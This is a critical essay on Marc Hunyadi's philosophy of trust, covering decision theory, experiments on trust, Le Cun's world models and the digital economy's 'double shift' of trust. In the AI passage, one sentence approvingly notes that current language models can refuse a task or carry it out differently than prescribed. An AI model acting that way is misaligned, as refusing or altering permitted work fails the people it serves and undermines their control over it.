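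Hunyadi's other argument is that citizens could never elect a new government if they could only extrapolate from past conduct. Even if the outgoing ministers have disappointed everybody, their opponents have no record in office to extrapolate from, so a vote for the opponents is a bet on what they will do. He thinks saving is also a bet, on how a currency will perform in the future, whatever its past.

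Voters do have some evidence about an untried government, such as its members' careers and the courts and parliament that will constrain them. Hunyadi does not deny this, but says that evidence can motivate a bet without settling it. That seems right, and it shows that a citizen's relation to her government is not much like her relation to the sunrise. Yet Hardin could agree that voting is a bet and still refuse to call it trust, since the voter knows no more about the officials' interests than before. The argument also does not refute Coleman's view, because a voter can judge that a new party has a 60 per cent chance of keeping its promises even though it has never held office.

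### Reading the odds off a bet

Since the 1920s, decision theorists have measured how strongly a person believes something by the bets she would accept. If the woman in the example lends 100 euros for a gain of 20, she acts as if she puts the chance of repayment above five in six, even if she never calculated it. Furlong's *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought* describes the economists' model, in which agents can attach a subjective probability to any future event. By this reasoning, a driver who passes an oncoming car also has odds in mind, at least implicitly, because he would stop if he thought a collision at all likely.

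Hunyadi's vocabulary leaves him open to this objection. He even says that Pascal's wager is the same trust as a child's trust in the floor, although Pascal argued for belief in God by weighing an infinite gain against a finite stake.

Hunyadi answers by describing action from the standpoint of the person acting. A driver who starts his car expects the engine to fire and the bridge on his way to work to hold, without computing the probability of either. This refutes the idea that people calculate whenever they trust, but it does not answer the decision theorist, who describes a pattern in people's choices and makes no claim about what they are thinking. Hunyadi is also poorly placed to object to that description, because on his account the bet itself is usually tacit. A driver who can bet without noticing can presumably also bet at certain odds without noticing them.

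Hunyadi could have made the better reply that an act of trust reveals a probability only to someone who already knows what the person stood to gain and lose. Suppose the borrower is the woman's brother, and helping him is worth another 80 euros to her. Her gain is then 100, the same as her possible loss, so she should lend if p is above one half. An onlooker who sees her hand over the money cannot tell whether she is lending because she expects repayment or because she wants to help her brother. The odds are still harder to find in cases of *fiance*, where people are unaware that they are trusting. If asked the odds that her chair will hold, a diner would name some figure, but she may have made it up to answer the question, since she had not thought about the chair before.

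Experiments also suggest that people do not treat trust as an ordinary gamble. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) say that Williamson, Coleman and Hardin all define trust as choosing the risky option, and point to research in which people's willingness to trust does not match their willingness to take risks. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (2003), participants chose between a sure payment and an uncertain one that could turn out better or worse. In one version another player decided the outcome, and in the other chance did, with the same payoffs. Participants stated the lowest probability of a good outcome at which they would give up the sure payment, and it was higher when another player decided. People seem to mind being betrayed more than being unlucky.

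A defender of the calculating view can account for this by counting betrayal as a further loss. If betrayal would hurt the lender as much as losing another 20 euros, her possible loss is 120 euros and she needs a probability above 6/7. Other findings are harder for him to explain. Evans and Krueger (2017), in *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust*, examined why people deciding whether to trust often give little weight to how likely the other person is to reciprocate. The likelihood affected decisions more when the experimenters supplied it as an objective probability, and more still when the figure was precise. So people can use odds they are given, but this doesn't show that they work out the odds for themselves. Evans and Krueger also found people more willing to trust than to take a risk on their own, which is hard to reconcile with the extra caution that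 Bohnet and Zeckhauser observed.

Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer suggest another explanation in *Trust Versus Rationality*, that people trust partly because they believe they ought to. This helps Hunyadi less than it might appear to, because his definition leaves out moral obligation. A decision theorist could again add a term to the sum, this time for the discomfort of showing distrust. He can always add another, but the more terms he adds after seeing the results, the less his probabilities explain. Hunyadi is therefore right that trust does not consist of calculating and that people don't usually calculate when they trust, but he has not shown that their bets cannot be assigned probabilities.

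### The child and the falling toy

Hunyadi applies the same argument to artificial intelligence in an excursus on *Quand la machine apprend* ("When the machine learns", 2019), by Yann Le Cun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Facebook. Le Cun was impressed by how much babies learn from watching the world. Following the psychologist Emmanuel Dupoux, he wrote that they can tell animate from inanimate objects at two months and have learned the laws of gravity and inertia after nine months. He wrote that parents should not scold an eight-month-old who keeps throwing his toy on the floor, because he is "learning the concept of gravity" and developing a capacity for prediction. Machines then had nothing comparable, and Le Cun said he would consider his career a success if they became as clever as a rat or a squirrel.

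He thought that what they lacked was a model of the world, by which he meant a function that predicts what will happen next:

next state = g(s, a, z).

The current state of the world is s, and a is an action. The hidden variable z, drawn at random, represents whatever the agent cannot know. If a child holds a toy over the edge of his chair and opens his hand, the next state has the toy on the floor, and where it lands depends on z. An agent with this function can plan by trying out series of actions in the model and carrying out the one that ends closest to its goal.

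Hunyadi objects that the child is learning how things behave, not the concept of gravity. A baby in Plato's time, when nobody had the concept, would have played the same game. Repeating it teaches the child what to expect of things. Hunyadi considers it misleading, though not exactly false, to call this learning to predict. Prediction is a deliberate attitude to a future event, and the child can predict only once he has a stock of expectations to work from. Hunyadi thinks Le Cun mistakes one kind of action, planning the means to an end, for our whole relation to the world. He accepts that the child has a "model of the world" in the sense that it would be different if things fell upwards, but not in the sense of a mathematical picture from which the child computes the future.

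Part of this dispute is about what "prediction" means. Le Cun's function describes what a system can anticipate, and he did not need to assume that babies make forecasts. A neural network does not contain the concept of gravity either, unless somebody puts it there. It changes gradually with each example until its outputs fit what usually comes next. This resembles how Hunyadi thinks experience gradually forms expectations.

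### Machines that can be surprised

Hunyadi infers from people's surprise that they have expectations they hadn't noticed, and researchers have since applied a similar test to machines. In 2025 a group at Meta that included Le Cun and Dupoux studied V-JEPA, a network that had learned from ordinary videos by predicting parts hidden from it. They borrowed a method from research on infants, who look longer at impossible events, such as an object that disappears behind a screen. The network's prediction errors were larger on impossible clips than on possible ones. Later that year Meta trained a successor on about sixty hours of robot recordings to predict the next state from the current state and an action. Robot arms using this successor picked up and moved objects in laboratories that had supplied none of the training data.

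Hunyadi's other example, about language, was someone who could build bridges and write algorithms but took the remark "it's hot in here" as an order to measure the temperature. Hunyadi wrote that people would call him a robot, because an ordinary listener hears a hint to open a window or offer a drink. Language models now understand such hints easily. A chatbot will usually suggest opening a window, and one that controls a thermostat can offer to turn it down. Hunyadi also thought that an intelligent relation to the world must include the ability to refuse a task or do it differently than prescribed, and current models do both.

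These results weaken the parts of the excursus that concern ability. Hunyadi called calculation a promising route to many applications but not to reproducing human intelligence, and it has taken machines well beyond the examples he chose. The results do not affect his claim that expectations, like pain or joy, exist only for the one who has them. Researchers measure V-JEPA's prediction error, but a large error is not evidence that the network feels surprise.

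However, the comparison with pain does not fit the rest of Hunyadi's theory. Nobody has a pain without feeling it, but the diner in his example counts on her chair without being aware of it. If people can have expectations they do not feel, a machine's lack of feeling is not enough to show that it has no expectations. Hunyadi could appeal to his definition of trust, which requires a bet with something to win or lose. A robot arm acts on what its model predicts a cup will do, and the cup may slip. Tests of the robot's abilities cannot show whether the robot itself loses anything when that happens.

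## The critique of digital society and the book's reception

In the second part of his 2020 book, Hunyadi asks what happens to trust when people shop, travel, work and talk through connected devices. He thinks they have less need to trust one another, because the devices are supposed to get them what they want without it. He calls this a tendency of the rate of trust to fall, adapting Marx's phrase about the rate of profit. He does not think people are becoming more suspicious of one another.

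### Convenience and its second purpose

Nobody forces people to adopt most digital tools, so Hunyadi first has to explain why they do. He appeals to a principle of convenience (*principe de commodité*): people choose whatever takes the least effort, time and thought. Older tools were useful too, but he believes that with digital ones the pleasure of using them comes first. He mentions employees who agree to have a chip implanted to enter their workplace more easily, though their employer can also use it to watch them.

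He considers this double purpose new in the history of technology. A mercury thermometer only shows the temperature. A weather app shows it more conveniently, but the company behind the app also collects data for its own ends. The two purposes usually depend on each other, since a satnav or a recommendation service works only by combining data from many users. Face-to-face deceit is an exception to what people normally expect, whereas a platform could not run without its second purpose.

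This is less new than Hunyadi says, because commercial television already entertained viewers in order to sell their attention to advertisers. Digital companies have added the ability to treat each user differently. Hunyadi takes a good example from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. The American insurer Allstate estimated how likely each customer was to look for a cheaper policy elsewhere and charged more to those who probably wouldn't, so customers paid extra because they liked convenience.

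Once most people have a tool, refusing it becomes difficult, because banks, public offices and employers assume that everyone has it. Hunyadi uses the term "way of life" (*mode de vie*) for a set of expectations that people can hardly refuse, and he thinks liberal societies are badly equipped to criticise a way of life. Their laws protect individual rights, such as the right to have one's data erased under the European Union's data protection regulation. But a society could put all of life online without violating anyone's rights. He therefore proposes trust as another standard.

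### Trust as a standard

Social theorists before him have looked for such standards. Habermas found one in communication, since anyone who makes a claim implicitly offers to give reasons for it, and Axel Honneth found one in people's need for recognition. Hunyadi objects that both take one part of experience for the whole, which he calls "moral metonymy". Habermas can explain how someone might justify an order, for example, but not what connects the person who gives it with the person who obeys. For Hunyadi, what each expects the other to do connects them. He considers trust more inclusive than justice, communication or recognition because it covers dealings with things as well as people, and more concrete because it belongs to the standpoint of the person acting. A driver who follows her satnav all day may suffer no injustice or contempt, but Hunyadi would still say that her relation to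 the world has changed.

Hunyadi's closest rival is the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who judges a society by whether people experience "resonance" in it, meaning that their work, family, music or natural surroundings seem to respond to them. Hunyadi admires the breadth of this idea. But resonance lasts only while someone feels it, and a favourite piece of music can fail to move the same listener the next day. Rosa therefore looks for stable "axes" along which the experience can recur. Hunyadi replies that a stable axis is something people can count on, so resonance depends on trust.

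That makes trust a condition of lasting resonance, but not a measure of how well people live. A prisoner can count on the timetable, the locks and the guards. Rosa can say what is wrong with his life, because nothing in it responds to him. A theory based only on dependable expectations could not identify the problem, since the prisoner has plenty of them.

Hunyadi's broad concept of trust causes another difficulty. If every action involves trust, no society can run short of it, and he agrees that it cannot disappear as long as people remain human. He therefore has to show that something about trust can still get worse.

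### From the seller to the system

Hunyadi begins with the wish to secure future enjoyment, which Hobbes had already described. He thinks that ratings, comparison sites and recommendations cater to this wish. He calls the search for a guaranteed result the logic of assurance (*logique de l'assurance*). In his interview with La Croix, he gave the example of someone looking for a good hotel or restaurant, who no longer needs to rely on her own experience or her friends' advice because she only has to trust the algorithms.

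His book follows an online purchase in more detail. A customer in a shop depends on a seller she can question and size up, whereas online she mainly expects the article to match its description and to reach her. The seller's honesty matters only as a means to this, and she discovers it afterwards from the quality of the goods. Reviews and other safeguards on the website make her feel safer, but Hunyadi insists that they are not themselves trust. She gives her trust when she clicks to buy, partly to the safeguards, which she vaguely knows can fail.

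After many successful orders, an online shopper clicks without thinking. Her trust has become *fiance*, the trust people place in a floor without being aware of it. It has also moved from the seller to a technical system. Hunyadi calls these two changes together a double shift of trust.

The customer knows very little about this system. Hunyadi borrows the French philosopher Laurent Jaffro's observation that personal computing spread once graphical interfaces replaced typed commands, because users could then manage with far less knowledge than administrators. Hunyadi concludes that users trust blindly and that the people who run the systems gain power over them. For instance, when someone types in a website's address, her computer asks a lookup service, usually her internet provider's, where to find the site. She relies on this service, probably without knowing that it exists, and states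 that censor the internet often have it return a false answer.

Two of his other cases fit the pattern less neatly. Strangers who chat online may not care who the other person is. If they decide to meet, each counts on the other to be who he claims to be, and identity checks or a record of past conduct can help. Hunyadi says that such checks improve the conditions for trust, while the trust lies in going to the meeting. A search engine user expects the system to deliver the information, but she bets very little until she acts on what she finds. Hunyadi mentions blockchains, shared digital records designed to let people deal without a trusted intermediary, only in passing, though they would have been an obvious fourth case.

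Hunyadi expects people who live this way to see one another as service providers with scores, and to treat a failure as a fault that calls for compensation, as under a contract, and no longer as a disappointment. He imagines that they will eventually pay for trust as office workers pay for a gym, and spend half a day on games in which they have to rely on partners who have paid for the same thrill.

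### What people lose

Hunyadi's claim that trust becomes "obsolete" in actions that technology has made secure contradicts his own account of trust. By his definition, the woman who clicks to buy is betting on the website, the payment system and the courier, so she makes at least as many bets as she did in the shop. He also holds that trust is greatest where people see the least risk, so her trust should be greatest when she clicks without worrying.

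In the book's conclusion he says more carefully that trust moves from human relations to technology. He told La Croix in August 2021 that digital technology bypasses trust rather than destroying it, and that its growth requires a gigantic transfer of trust to technical systems. Five months earlier he had told Martin that digital technology would go on destroying trust. Only the August statement agrees with his theory. If he is right, people have fewer occasions to count on one another.

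Whether this is a loss depends on what those occasions are good for. Hunyadi's remark that people can change what others expect of them suggests one answer. A child disputes his parents' rules, and workers who demand higher pay or campaigners who oppose child labour are trying to change expectations that once looked fixed. A customer in a shop can ask the seller to put something aside for her or lower the price. With an online form, she can only fill in the required box or abandon the purchase. Hunyadi says that such systems treat people less as trusting individuals than as predictable ones.

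The person who would have been trusted may also lose something. Hunyadi observes elsewhere in the book that people sometimes become reliable because someone has trusted them. A buyer who counts only on the refund does not give the seller the chance to become reliable through trust. The seller may behave just as well to protect his rating, but then nobody has relied on his character.

The first loss seems more serious, and it has little to do with how much people trust. A clerk at a counter who applied a rigid form would also cause it, while a website whose users helped write its rules might avoid it. The problem is who sets the expectations. Hunyadi comes close to saying this when he complains that digital companies define what people must do, require it for access to goods and services, and then monitor whether they comply.

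Hunyadi's other good argument, which does not depend on the falling rate of trust, is that digital companies need to hide their second purpose. If so, they fail Kant's test of publicity, because their success depends on secrecy. He also doubts that many people would choose the present rules on data if they had to decide rationally before becoming users. But he admits that warnings about data collection have little effect on people who find a tool convenient. Many users know roughly what companies do with their data and carry on, so secrecy cannot be the only thing sustaining the arrangement.

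### Guarantees between strangers

Ratings and guarantees also let people deal with strangers they would otherwise avoid. Suppose a woman finds a used camera online for 100 euros that is worth 150 to her. She gains 50 euros if the seller is honest and loses 100 if he sends nothing, so by Coleman's rule she should buy only if she thinks the chance that he is honest is above 2/3. Knowing nothing about him, she puts it at 1/2 and doesn't buy.

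Now suppose the website promises to refund 80 euros if the camera never comes. Her possible loss falls to 20 euros, so she buys because a chance above 2/7 that the camera will arrive is now enough. Good ratings would have a similar effect by raising her estimate of the seller's honesty. Either way, she bets on a person she would not have bet on before, which in Hunyadi's terms is a new act of trust.

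If the website refunds the full 100 euros, she has almost nothing at stake with the seller and is betting on the website's promise. The logic of assurance has then replaced trust between her and the seller, as Hunyadi describes. So security can either increase trust between strangers or make it unnecessary, depending on how much they can still lose through each other. His example of people who meet after talking online is similar to the partial refund, because identity checks help bring them together but they still have to count on each other once they are sitting in a café.

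The first part of his book also supports this objection. Hunyadi treats driving licences and health inspections there as rules that help strangers count on each other, but when a website does the same with ratings, he sees assurance replacing trust. He could answer that the public recognises and accepts the rules behind a licence, whereas a company writes its own. That difference is real, but it again concerns who controls the rules.

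Research on the internet and trust is mixed. *Broadband Internet and Social Capital* (2018) reports that fast internet had no apparent effect on how often people met their friends or talked to their neighbours, or on whether they trusted other people. It explains the last result by arguing that trust depends on values and perceptions, so time spent online does not crowd it out. *Online networks destroy social trust* (2014) states the opposite conclusion in its title. The 2018 paper mentions rudeness from strangers on sites such as Facebook and Twitter as one way this could happen. But such rudeness would make people warier of each other, and Hunyadi does not claim that they are becoming warier.

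Neither paper tests his claim directly. A survey can record how much people say they trust others, which he would call having trust, but he predicts that people will have fewer occasions to give it. To test that, researchers would have to count how often people depend on someone's conduct without a platform's guarantee. Both papers also appeared before the pandemic moved so much of daily life online.

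### The interviews of 2021

Hunyadi applied the theory to the lockdowns in the two newspaper interviews. He told Martin that there was no general crisis of trust, only local crises concerning particular institutions or policies. He said the Belgian authorities did not return citizens' trust and treated them like children, when they could have explained the measures and relied on people's sense of responsibility, as Sweden partly did. He thought remote work showed what digital society was becoming, because it reduced a job to completing a task and took away the company of colleagues.

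Martin objected that people are not sheep and that some were already refusing the system. Hunyadi expected a swing back, perhaps towards trust, but said that digital capitalism would keep reducing trust as long as people were satisfied with life in the cockpit. This makes his prediction hard to refute, because he can treat compliance as confirming the tendency and resistance as a temporary reaction.

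Speaking to La Croix, Hunyadi was more conciliatory. He said that digital tools help people enormously, including diabetics and mushroom pickers, and that critics should target digital capitalism rather than technology. He recommended teaching children about digital technology and spending time offline, but thought this far too little without a political institution equal to the largest technology companies. Such an institution could give the public some control over the rules that companies now write alone, but it would not make anyone more likely to trust a shopkeeper. His remedy therefore suits the complaint about control better than the complaint about trust.

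### The 2023 restatement

*Faire confiance à la confiance* appeared in a series for "those who want to change the world", run with the Fondation Danielle Mitterrand, which campaigns for social and ecological change. Hunyadi describes its theory of trust as a summary of the one he developed in 2020. He still distinguishes the same three kinds of thing that people trust and argues that trust makes the will depend on something outside it. He still holds that digital technology strengthens the individualism of the cockpit.

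Hunyadi argues that climate change, the exhaustion of natural resources, growing inequality and the hold of digital technology over people's minds are "systemic" crises, which no individual or state controls. His background hypothesis is that they all stem from modern individualism and its insistence on free will. He does not reject individualism altogether, but finds two versions more plausible: the young Marx's view that individuals flourish through their relations with the world and with others, and the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor's view that people form their identity in dialogue.

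The hypothesis is much harder to defend than the theory of trust. The Soviet Union did not make the free individual will its guiding principle, yet its planners diverted so much water to cotton fields that most of the Aral Sea dried up. Individualism may, as Hunyadi also says, make some of these crises harder to solve without being their common source.

Cazzato (2025), in *L'individuo cabina di pilotaggio* ("The cockpit individual"), reviewed *Credere nella fiducia* ("Believing in trust") for *Conquiste del Lavoro*, the newspaper of the Italian trade union confederation CISL. The book's title and its length of 120 pages indicate that it is the 2023 book, not the longer work of 2020. Cazzato praises it and raises no objections. He emphasises that people who pursue their own desires come to see others as obstacles, hope at best for neutrality from them, and ask the same of the state.

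Cazzato compares Hunyadi's idea of trust with Habermas's view that speakers cannot avoid certain presuppositions when they communicate. Although Hunyadi criticises Habermas, the comparison fits in one respect, since both describe something that nobody can opt out of. It also raises again the difficulty of using trust as a standard. Cazzato writes that anyone who cares about social cohesion must recognise that trust is everywhere, but if trust is everywhere, it does not need protecting. Trust between people may need protecting, but to defend it, Hunyadi has to explain why it is worth more than trust in a machine.
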